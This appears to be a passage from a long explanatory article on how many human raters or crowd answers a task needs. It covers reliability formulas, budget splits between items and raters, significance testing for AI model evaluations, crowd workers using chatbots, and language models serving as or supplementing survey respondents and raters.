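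A more elaborate method also scores workers on how well their answers to the real questions agree with everybody else's. It needs only about ℓ/√q controls, where q is the number of real questions, so one control per worker can be enough on a very long list. But needing so few controls depends on the method's model of the workers being right. When Liu and colleagues simulated biased workers but used a method that assumed no bias, the best number of controls rose to almost half of all questions, and the elaborate method did worse than the simple one.

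Their two real data sets show that the best way to combine estimates depends on how workers differ. When 155 students guessed the prices of 80 household items, they all tended to guess too low, and correcting for bias worked much better than giving more weight to the less noisy students. When 386 people predicted the points difference in 245 American football games, they had no systematic bias but differed in noise, and weighting worked better. Selection alone would not have been enough for the price data, since a group of the best students would still have guessed too low.

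The square-root rule doesn't apply to a one-off task, where each worker answers only one real question. For a fixed number of paid answers, the best design under the model is then one control question per worker, which gives four times the noise variance that the same money would give if the biases were known. Someone who needs one number from strangers will often do better to average everyone's answers.

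## Splitting a fixed budget between more items and more raters per item

A buyer often has a long list of items and a fixed budget. A budget of 1,000 answers can cover 1,000 items with one person each or 100 items with ten people each. If N is the number of items and K is the number of people who rate each one, the buyer pays for N × K answers. A larger K makes each item's estimate more precise but leaves money for fewer items.

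### One average or many values

Someone who wants to know the average number of calories in restaurant dishes can draw a random sample of dishes and ask crowd workers about them. If the dishes' true values have a standard deviation of d, and people's estimates of the same dish have a standard deviation of σ, the mean of all the answers has a variance of

d²/N + σ²/(NK).

The first term comes from the luck of which dishes are in the sample, and the second from the noise in people's estimates. For a fixed total of M answers, N is M/K, and the variance becomes

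(Kd² + σ²)/M.

This is smallest when K is 1. The noise term is the same however the buyer divides the answers, but a sample with fewer dishes is less representative. The table uses 1,000 answers, with d = 20 and σ = 30.

| People per item (K) | Items (N) | Typical error of the overall average | Typical noise in one item's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.1 | 30.0 |
| 5 | 200 | 1.7 | 13.4 |
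| 10 | 100 | 2.2 | 9.5 |
| 25 | 40 | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| 100 | 10 | 6.4 | 3.0 |

With one answer per dish, the overall average is accurate, but the value for any single dish is nearly useless. Comparing individual dishes might require ten or more people per dish, which would nearly double the error of the overall average.

The table leaves out bias that raters share. A bias that is the same for every item would remain in both columns. A shared error that varies from item to item acts like a larger d. It averages out over many items, but increasing K does not remove it from any single item's value.

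Even for an overall average, K > 1 can be better than K = 1, because finding or preparing an item may cost more than an answer. If an item costs c₁ and an answer costs c, the best K is (σ/d)√(c₁/c). With items at $1 and answers at 2.5 cents, that is 9 or 10 people per item in this example. With only one answer per item, a buyer also can't separate noise from real differences between items, which is a reason to collect second answers for at least some of them.

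If the list is fixed and every item needs a value, the buyer can apply the cost formula for a single quantity to each item. If the budget is also fixed, it is usually best to spread the answers evenly, because the first few answers about an item help the most. In *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting*, Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026) measured this for categorical emotion labels by testing how well some annotators' votes on an item predicted another annotator's vote. On three data sets, the second vote improved the prediction only 32 to 38 per cent as much as the first.

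### Ratings with no true value

When people rate how funny a joke is or how similar two words are, there is no true value to compare their answers with. The buyer can still ask for a stable average, one that a new group of raters would roughly reproduce.

The usual measure of stability is reliability, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between items. For a single rater it is r = d²/(d² + σ²), where d now describes how much the items' long-run average ratings differ. This is also the correlation to expect between two people's ratings. Averaging K ratings divides σ² by K, and the result rearranges to

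reliability = Kr/(1 + (K−1)r).

This is the Spearman-Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published independently in 1910. If single ratings have a reliability of 0.25, the average of 12 has a reliability of 3/3.75, or 0.8. The table gives the number of raters needed for three targets.

| Reliability of one rater | Raters for 0.8 | Raters for 0.9 | Raters for 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
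| 0.10 | 36 | 81 | 171 |
| 0.25 | 12 | 27 | 57 |
| 0.50 | 4 | 9 | 19 |

Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, tested the formula on 353 pairs of words. Mechanical Turk workers rated the similarity of the words in each pair from 1 to 10, with 13 ratings per pair in each of two rounds. Single ratings from the two rounds had a reliability of 0.574, and averages of 13 had a reliability of 0.940, compared with the 0.946 the formula predicts. The formula also predicted the reliability of larger groups well from only two ratings per pair, so a buyer can calculate K from a small pilot. For a list of this length, the pilot would take 706 answers and cost about $18 at the 2.5 cents per answer in Simoiu's study.

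The pilot has to use the same kind of items as the full list. DeBruine points out in *How many raters do I need?* that stable averages take more raters when the raters differ a lot or the items differ little. In the example with d = 20 and σ = 30, a reliability of 0.8 takes 9 raters. If the buyer keeps only similar items, so that d falls to 10, it takes 36, even though the raters are no worse.

A stable average can still be wrong. The Spearman-Brown formula gives reliability as r times the effective crowd size from the first section, but the two measures use different correlations. Effective crowd size falls as people's errors become more correlated, while reliability rises as their ratings become more correlated, because it counts everything they share as a real difference between items. If a photograph misleads everyone in the same way, their average is wrong but highly reliable.

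In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, for example, Kramer, Mileva and Ritchie (2018) note that people tend to agree about who looks trustworthy, even though there is limited evidence that these impressions are accurate. They also criticise the usual measure of such agreement, Cronbach's α, because it measures the reliability of the average and so rises as researchers add raters, even if the raters agree no more than before. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of 80 raters whose judgements correlate at only 0.10 has a reliability of 0.90.

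The average may also be a poor guide to what any one person thinks. Kramer and colleagues had groups of ten students rate 200 faces, with each group rating one trait. For trustworthiness and dominance, personal taste explained about as much of the variation as shared taste did. With enough raters, a buyer can get a stable average of such ratings, but individuals will still disagree with it.

### Comparing two AI models

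Developers often test AI models against human ratings, for instance to see which of two models better judges how toxic a comment is. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, studied how many items and ratings such a test needs. They found that 5 to 10 ratings per item were not enough for many common performance measures.

No public data set had enough ratings to test this directly, so Homan and colleagues used a simulator fitted to seven data sets, treating all ratings as numeric scores. For each item, the simulator draws an average rating and a spread, and then K human ratings. Model A is an ideal model because its K scores per item are drawn from the same distribution as the human ratings. Model B's scores are shifted up or down by a random amount on each item. Because model A is better by design, a test with enough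 data should detect the difference.

One measure was mean absolute error, the distance between a model's average score for an item and the average human rating, averaged over all items. The table gives the smallest total number of ratings, N × K, that produced a significant result (p < 0.05), and the K that worked best with that total. Model B's scores were shifted by at most 0.1 for the small difference and 0.2 for the large one.

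| Items rated | Small difference: total ratings | Best K | Large difference: total ratings | Best K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments, for toxicity | 2,000 | 100 | 500 | 50 |
| Tweets, for offensiveness | 20,000 | 100 | 2,500 | 50 |
| Products, by reviewers | 4,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Tweets about Brexit, for hate speech | 100,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| Chatbot conversations, for abuse | 10,000 | 100 | 2,000 | 50 |
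| Arabic tweets, for misogyny | 20,000 | 100 | 4,000 | 100 |
| Comments, for hate speech | 4,000 | 10 | 200 | 1 |

Homan and colleagues conclude that a test with 1,000 items needs at least 25 raters per item to reach significance on this measure. Those 25,000 ratings would cost $625 at 2.5 cents each. They also tested a measure that counts the items on which one model comes closer to the human average, and concluded that it benefits more from extra items than from extra ratings per item. For the large difference, its best K was indeed lower than in the table on five of the seven data sets, but for the small difference it was still 100 on six of them.

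This result differs from the earlier calculation, in which K = 1 was best for an average over all items, because absolute errors can't be negative. Noise therefore adds to them on every item instead of cancelling out.

Suppose, for example, that people's ratings of an item have a spread of 30, and model B's scores are shifted by up to 20 in either direction. With K = 1, noise alone puts model A's score about 34 units from the human rating, and the shift puts model B's score only 1.2 units farther away on average. With K = 50, noise puts model A's score 4.8 units away, and the shift puts model B's score 6.1 units farther.

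The next table assumes 1,000 human ratings in total and gives the difference between the models in standard errors. A difference of about 2 is statistically significant. In one column, as in the simulator, each model gives K scores per item, and these vary as much as people's. In the other, each model gives a single fixed score per item, so only the human ratings contain noise.

| Ratings per item | Items | Models that vary like people | Models with fixed scores |
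|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.2 | 5.2 |
| 5 | 200 | 2.3 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 100 | 2.9 | 5.5 |
| 25 | 40 | 3.4 | 5.2 |
| 50 | 20 | 3.5 | 4.7 |
| 100 | 10 | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| 250 | 4 | 2.6 | 2.9 |

When the models' answers vary like people's, the best K is about 50, because a larger K reduces the noise in the models' scores as well as in the human ratings. When the models' scores are fixed, any K from 1 to 25 works about equally well. Homan and colleagues don't make this comparison, but it suggests that their large values of K depend partly on how random the models are. If a model's answers are random but cheap, a developer could average many of them and pay for fewer human ratings per item.

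### Labels instead of scores

In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) did a similar study of categories, such as toxic or not toxic. They fitted a simulator to five sets of labels and tried nine budgets between 100 and 50,000 ratings, with up to 500 ratings per item. For each item, the simulator draws the probability that a person will choose each label. Labels from the simulated humans and model A follow those probabilities, while model B's probabilities are partly random.

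Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, compare the choice between items and raters to judging a restaurant. A thousand people could each try one meal, which gives an overall impression, or 20 people could all try the same 50 meals, which reveals more about each dish. The better choice depends on how the developer measures performance. Accuracy is the share of items on which the model's most common label matches the humans'. Total variation compares the full proportions, so a model split 60 to 40 differs from people split 90 to 10. The table gives results for a model B whose probabilities were 30 per cent noise.

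| Items labelled | Accuracy: total ratings | Best K | Total variation: total ratings | Best K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments, for toxicity | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Chatbot conversations, for safety | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Texts, for offensiveness, 21 countries | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Tweets about jobs, 5 categories | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Tweets about jobs, 12 categories | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

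For accuracy, one or two labels per item were usually best. Total variation required many more labels per item, since one person's label is weak evidence of how a whole population would divide. *Forest vs Tree* concludes that 1,000 ratings or fewer, almost always with more than 10 per item, are enough on every data set for at least one measure.

These totals are less practical than they look because they cover so few items. A thousand ratings with 120 per item cover eight items, and 250 ratings with 240 per item cover one. That is enough in the simulator because it adds the same kind of noise to model B on every item. A real model may fail only on sarcasm or on one dialect, and a test with eight comments would probably miss this. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't try other kinds of noise or check the results by collecting new data. The choice of statistic also matters, since for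 total variation the K that gave the narrowest confidence intervals was between 1 and 8 on all five data sets.

### Raters who are harsh on every item

Both simulators treat the ratings of each item as independent of all the others. In practice, the same person usually rates many items, and someone who is harsh on one is likely to be harsh on the next. If the same K people rate all N items, and their harshness has a standard deviation of h, the variance of the overall average becomes

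d²/N + h²/K + σ²/(NK),

where σ now covers only the noise that is new with each rating. Adding items doesn't reduce the middle term, so K = 1 can be a bad choice even for an overall average.

Pandita, Welty and colleagues measured the effect in a May 2026 follow-up, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, again with categories. They drew repeated samples from real labels, including a data set in which the same 123 people had rated all 350 chatbot conversations for safety. For a measure that compares the proportions of labels, the best K was 40 when they drew new raters for every conversation and 100 when they kept the same raters for all conversations. On the toxicity data, where the same people had labelled batches of 20 comments, the best K rose from 9 to 20, and the total number of ratings needed rose from 500 to 1,000.

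The rise to 100 is approximate because, above 10, Pandita and colleagues tested only multiples of 20 and stopped at 100, so the true best K could be higher. When the difference between the models was smaller, the best K for the conversations rose only from 80 to 100, but the total number of ratings needed rose from 1,000 to 2,500. For accuracy on the toxicity data, the best K stayed at 1 while the total rose from 500 to 2,500.

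A buyer of crowd work can avoid much of this problem by limiting how many items each worker rates, as Wong and Paritosh did with their word pairs. The raters' harshness then varies from item to item and averages out with the other noise.

### When one or two raters are enough

Research on translation quality led to nearly the opposite recommendation. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) used machine translations of 181 documents. Three professional translators marked the errors in each document's translations, and each error counted towards a numeric score. The researchers then simulated smaller studies by sampling from these scores, and checked how often a repeat study would preserve the order of every pair of translation systems that the first study had found to be significantly different.

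For the same number of ratings, scoring every document once gave more stable rankings than scoring half as many documents twice. This follows from the variance calculation because Riley and colleagues ranked the systems by their average scores. Those averages aren't calculated from distances to a human rating, so the errors of a translator who is too harsh on one document and too lenient on another largely cancel. Differences between documents affected the rankings more, and only scoring more documents could reduce that effect.

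Rankings were also much more stable when one translator scored all the systems' versions of a document, because that translator's harshness then affected every system alike. For translations into German, this roughly doubled the chance of a stable ranking compared with assigning translations without this rule.

These raters were trained professionals, and Riley and colleagues warn that the advice may not suit other raters. They also cite a 2015 study by Graham and colleagues, who had untrained crowd workers score translations. Graham and colleagues wanted a trustworthy score for each translation instead of a ranking of systems, and they concluded that each translation needed at least 15 ratings.

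Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) also chose a small K in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*. They tested short descriptions, such as "lizard", of what makes a single unit in an image-recognition network respond. Mechanical Turk workers marked which pictures contained the thing described, and the researchers calculated how strongly those marks correlated with the unit's activity. The marks were yes-or-no labels, but the correlation was a single number for each description, estimated over many pictures.

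Workers received 6 cents for judging 15 pictures, or $0.004 per judgement. Oikarinen and colleagues chose 90 pictures and 2 workers per picture, which cost $0.72 per description, or $720 for the study's 1,000 descriptions. Having three workers label every picture in the collection would have cost about $600 per description.

Most of the saving came from choosing the pictures well. A random sample of 90 might contain no lizards, so the researchers used an automated image model to pick pictures likely to be informative, then corrected the calculation for this selection. The method needed about a thirtieth as many labels as random sampling for the same accuracy.

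A second worker helps when the target is rare, because most single "yes" answers are then false alarms. In a small trial with known answers, workers were wrong about 13 per cent of the time. At that error rate, if one picture in 100 contains a lizard, a single "yes" is correct only 6 per cent of the time, and two independent ones are correct 31 per cent of the time. When the researchers combined the workers' answers with the image model's own guess, one worker per picture was about as good as two, but they paid for two so that the results would also be accurate without the model.

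## Language models among the crowd workers and in their place

All the crowd sizes so far are based on the assumption that each answer is a separate person's judgement. But crowd workers can now pass a question to a language model, and 30 workers who consult the same model may give a buyer little more than one opinion. The damage depends on how many workers do this, which varies greatly between platforms, and on how similar a model's answers are to one another.

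### How many answers come from a model

In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33 to 46 per cent of workers on Mechanical Turk had used a language model to summarise a text, a task that makes using one tempting. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a more ordinary survey, about drones and privacy, in the summer of 2025. They flagged participants who admitted using a model or whose copying and pasting suggested it. These made up 8 per cent of 50 people on Prolific, a platform popular with academic researchers, and 83.7 per cent of 49 people on Mechanical Turk. Two-fifths of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been the same person.

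These figures are for written answers, and someone who pastes in a model's text may still choose numbers without the model's help. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all passed the survey's multiple-choice comprehension check, but only 67 per cent of the flagged participants did, compared with 91 per cent of the others. Xu and Malkin suspect that many of the flagged participants clicked at random.

Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, observed the behaviour directly. They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers to 712,930 submissions made between December 2022 and February 2026. The workers had used ChatGPT for 1 per cent of these submissions, and the share did not rise over time. About two-thirds of the workers had used it for at least one submission, but 5 per cent of them accounted for 64 per cent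 of the assisted work. The count leaves out other chatbots, which most of these workers also used, but everyone in the sample used ChatGPT weekly, which probably raises the figure above Prolific's average.

Fully automated respondents are also rare outside Mechanical Turk. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a 2026 study led by Andrew Gordon of Prolific, tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms and found that automated agents gave 11 to 16 per cent of responses on Mechanical Turk and at most 1 per cent elsewhere. Most of these agents looked like scripted bots, which answer badly, whereas language models did better than people on nearly all the quality measures.

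Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports that, in a study funded by Prolific, the company's own detector caught all 125 surveys completed by AI agents and flagged none of the 124 completed by people. The political scientist Sean Westwood objected that outside researchers can't check the tool. Flagging none of 124 people is also consistent with a false alarm rate of about 2 per cent.

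False alarms matter more when cheating is rare. Prolific's *Authenticity checks* gives a false-positive rate of 0.6 per cent for an earlier check that screens written answers. If 1 per cent of answers are assisted and the check catches them all, it also flags about six unassisted answers for every ten assisted ones.

Neither check helps much when workers supply numbers. One looks for automated software and the other for machine-written text, so a worker who reads a number off a chatbot and types it in would probably pass both. Yet about half of the assisted work that Sehgal and colleagues found involved a choice, a rating or an exact answer. Researchers mostly rely on style to spot model-written answers, and a bare number has none. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers had noticed such answers, usually because of how they read. The threat of losing payment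 is no deterrent either, since workers were paid for 99.6 per cent of assisted work, including all 60 cases in which the instructions had clearly banned AI.

### Thirty answers, some from one model

The effective crowd size formula shows how much a buyer could lose. What follows is a calculation, not a finding. Suppose that m of n answers come from one model, that the model's errors correlate at ρ from one answer to the next, and that every answer has the same error variance. If the other people's errors are independent, the effective crowd size is

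n²/(n + m(m−1)ρ).

The table uses 30 answers and a ρ of 0.95, close to measured values given below. In the last column, people's errors also have a correlation of 0.1 with each other and with the model's errors.

| Answers from the model | Effective size, people independent | Effective size, people correlated |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 30.0 | 7.7 |
| 3 | 25.2 | 7.4 |
| 6 | 15.4 | 6.3 |
| 9 | 9.1 | 5.1 |
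| 15 | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| 25 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

If 1 per cent of answers are assisted, as on Prolific, about 96 in 100 crowds of 30 contain at most one assisted answer, and the loss is negligible. The last row shows the worst case for Mechanical Turk, in which everyone Xu and Malkin would flag takes the number from the same model.

A more accurate model does less harm. If its errors have half the spread of a person's, nine model answers in an otherwise independent crowd of 30 reduce the effective size to 22 instead of 9. Thirty such answers would be worth about four people, the same as a single model answer.

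### Models guessing at a jar

A buyer could also skip the workers and ask models directly. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (September 2026), Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues put three small, cheap models through much the same procedure as the people in their chatrooms. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite estimated how many plastic disks were in the jar in each of 14 photographs. The true numbers ranged from 38 to 589, and a one-euro coin beside the jar showed the scale.

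Each model gave 12 separate estimates per photograph. The researchers then formed 12 groups, each with one copy of every model. The models in each group exchanged short messages for up to ten rounds until they agreed on a number. The errors are on a base-10 logarithmic scale, and the last column gives them as ratios.

| Estimate | Mean squared error | Typically wrong by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
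| One separate answer | 0.230 | 3.0 |
| Average of one answer from each model | 0.195 | 2.8 |
| One group's agreed answer | 0.164 | 2.5 |
| One model's private answer after the discussion | 0.159 | 2.5 |

The average of 12 agreed answers also beat the average of all 36 separate answers. More separate answers would hardly have helped. If the fall from 0.230 to 0.195 came entirely from noise shrinking as 1/n, the error would be about 0.179 with 36 separate answers and 0.178 with an unlimited number, both worse than the error of a single agreed answer. On this estimate, even one separate answer contained more than three times as much shared error as noise.

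None of these crowds was accurate. One person looking at a jar with this many objects is typically wrong by a factor of 1.4 to 2.1, according to the lines that Kao and colleagues fitted to people's guesses. The comparison is rough because a photograph may be harder to judge than a real jar. Stronger models may do much better than these three.

The discussion helped only when the models differed. Groups made of three copies of one model did no better than the average of their separate answers. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues conclude that diversity makes discussion work. But Gemini was by far the best of the three models at this task, and the average of its separate answers beat the mixed groups' agreed answers. Mixed groups could also produce these results by simply moving towards Gemini's number, since a group of copies has no better member to follow.

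However, a buyer could not have known in advance that Gemini would do best. It also led in forecasting football matches, but Claude was best at predicting which research papers a conference had accepted. To find the right model for a new task, a buyer needs to test the candidates on questions with known answers, just as with workers.

### Many people or one person guessing again

Averaging answers from copies of one model removes little error because the copies tend to make the same mistake. Brenne and Meske (2026), in *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd*, asked three larger models for eight quantities, 30 times each. The quantities included the fuel a car uses in its lifetime and the average share price of an unnamed company in 2024. Each model's answers formed one crowd, and a fourth crowd pooled ten answers from each model. The table compares the error of the average with the average error of single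 answers.

| Answers averaged | Median reduction in error | Range over the eight quantities |
|---|---|---|
| 30 from GPT-5 | 18% | 7% to 53% |
| 30 from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37% | 1% to 94% |
| 30 from Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2% | 0% to 67% |
| 10 from each | 27% | 11% to 74% |

Claude gained least because it gave nearly the same answer every time. The pooled crowd beat the average accuracy of the three single-model crowds for seven of the eight quantities, but it beat the best of them for only three. For both share prices in the test, all three models' median answers were too low, by between 17 and 29 per cent.

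The largest set of measured error correlations comes from Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* They gave 16 models 961 survey questions and asked what percentage of a population had chosen each answer. When four of the models answered everything twice, the errors of each model's two runs correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. Errors correlated at 0.68 to 0.81 between GPT and Claude models of similar accuracy.

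With a correlation of 0.94, averaging unlimited answers from one model is worth 1.06 single answers, whereas unlimited guesses from one casino player were worth about 1.5 people. Repeated answers from a model therefore resemble repeated guesses from one person, but are more alike than most people's. Answers from different companies' models were about as alike as two guesses by the same casino player. The comparison is approximate because Bang and colleagues' measure counts a constant bias as shared error, while the casino measure leaves it out.

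Agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right. When the best model's estimate of a percentage was off by more than five points, the second-best model's was off in the same direction 93 per cent of the time.

### How many people a model is worth

Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, define a model's rater equivalence as the smallest number of human raters whose combined answer scores higher than the model's. To find it, they draw panels of one or more raters from existing data and score each panel against other people's ratings. They plot the average score against panel size to get a power curve, then find where the model's score falls on it. In their example, a model that scores slightly below a panel of two has a rater equivalence of 1.96. A poor rule for combining the raters' answers lowers the curve and makes the model look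 better than it is.

Bang and colleagues apply the same idea to surveys. If V is the variance of one respondent's answer and G is the model's mean squared error, the model is worth V/G respondents. The 16 models they tested were worth 6 to 23 respondents on the older surveys, and 7 to 49 on 250 questions from polls conducted after the models' training. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest value on both sets. The stricter formula in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) gives values roughly half as large for the older surveys.

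These numbers are less impressive than they seem because each survey respondent reports only their own choice. If opinion splits 60 to 40, a poll of 23 people typically misses the true percentages by about 10 points. The study does not show how many people's guesses of the percentage would have to be averaged to match a model, and that number could be much smaller. The averages also hide large failures on some questions, with the worst tenth accounting for half of the best model's squared error.

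Combining models adds little to these values. If their errors had been unrelated, the 16 models together would have been worth 207 respondents on the older surveys. Their best weighted average was worth 25, only two more than Claude Fable 5.2 alone.

Two other 2026 studies of numeric ratings report correlations that let us estimate a rater equivalence. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), people and models rated how appropriate language learners' replies were. Reliability was 0.69 for one person's ratings and 0.87 for the average of three people's. The average of 12 model ratings, from three models with four prompts each, correlated at 0.88 with the three people's average. By the Spearman-Brown formula, it would take the average of between three and four other people's ratings to match that correlation.

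The models in *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation, did worse. Ratings correlated at about 0.70 between two people, 0.59 to 0.70 between a model and a person, and 0.79 to 0.86 between two models. If we take 0.65 as typical for a model and a person, Hogarth's formula predicts that the average of three models would correlate with a person's ratings at 0.69, and the average of an unlimited number at 0.71. The average of two people would correlate with a third person's ratings at 0.76. No number of these models would therefore match the average of two people, because the models agree with one another more than with people.

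### Adding a model to a human sample

A model worth only a few people can still reduce the number of human answers needed. Bang and colleagues treat the prediction of a model worth r respondents as r extra answers. With n real respondents, the estimate becomes

(n × human average + r × model's prediction)/(n + r),

which is worth n + r respondents. When they tested this with a weighted set of models on surveys that had not informed the weights, 5 real respondents became worth 29, and 100 became worth 123. The gain is nearly the same number of people each time, so it matters most to a buyer who can afford only a few.

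Real answers also made the model itself more useful. On one set of weekly polls, Claude Fable 5.2 alone was worth 31 respondents. Adding 12 other models raised this by only 1.5 respondents, while showing Claude Fable 5.2 the real results of three other questions from the same poll raised it by 7.

The n + r rule assumes that the human sample is unbiased, which is reasonable when people report their own opinions but not when they guess at a quantity. When they guess, a model that makes different mistakes can be worth more than the rule implies. The invented crowd from the first section has a spread of 30 and a bias of 5, so the average of a hundred people's estimates has a typical error of 5.8. Adding a model with a typical error of 10, unrelated to the crowd's, reduces this to 5.0 under the best weights, about what an unlimited number of people would achieve. If the model's errors correlate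 with the crowd's at 0.58 or more, adding it doesn't help.

For a long list of items, a model can label everything while people label a random sample. The estimated overall average is the model's average over all items plus the average difference (human label minus model label) in the sample. This difference corrects the model's bias. The remaining noise depends on how much the differences vary, so fewer human labels are needed when the model's labels mostly agree with people's.

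*Beyond Hard Labels* (Wang and Li, 2026) extends this correction to regression, which measures how one thing varies with another, such as how much more opinion left-leaning news outlets print than centrist ones. Wang and Li tested three models on three collections of categorized texts. The errors are in percentage points.

| Texts | Human labels used | Error, human labels only | Error, with a model's help |
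|---|---|---|---|
| News sentences | 500 | 12.35 | 10.42 to 11.30 |
| Online comments | 300 comments | 5.23 | 4.66 to 4.81 |
| Protest reports | 450 | 5.19 | 4.09 to 4.30 |

If the error falls with the square root of the number of labels, a buyer could match the human-only results with 15 to 38 per cent fewer human labels. These figures use the probability that the model gave each category. Wang and Li calculate that, at the smaller budgets they tested, using these probabilities instead of only the most likely category reduced the human judgements needed for the news sentences by 5.7 to 11.9 per cent.

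Correcting a model's estimates with human labels does not always reduce the error. On the protest reports, all three models had lower errors, between 3.4 and 4.1 points, without human labels, because their bias was smaller than the noise the human sample added. On the news sentences, one model's uncorrected probabilities gave an error of 16.8 points, compared with 12.35 from human labels alone. A buyer who had collected no human labels could not have known which case applied.
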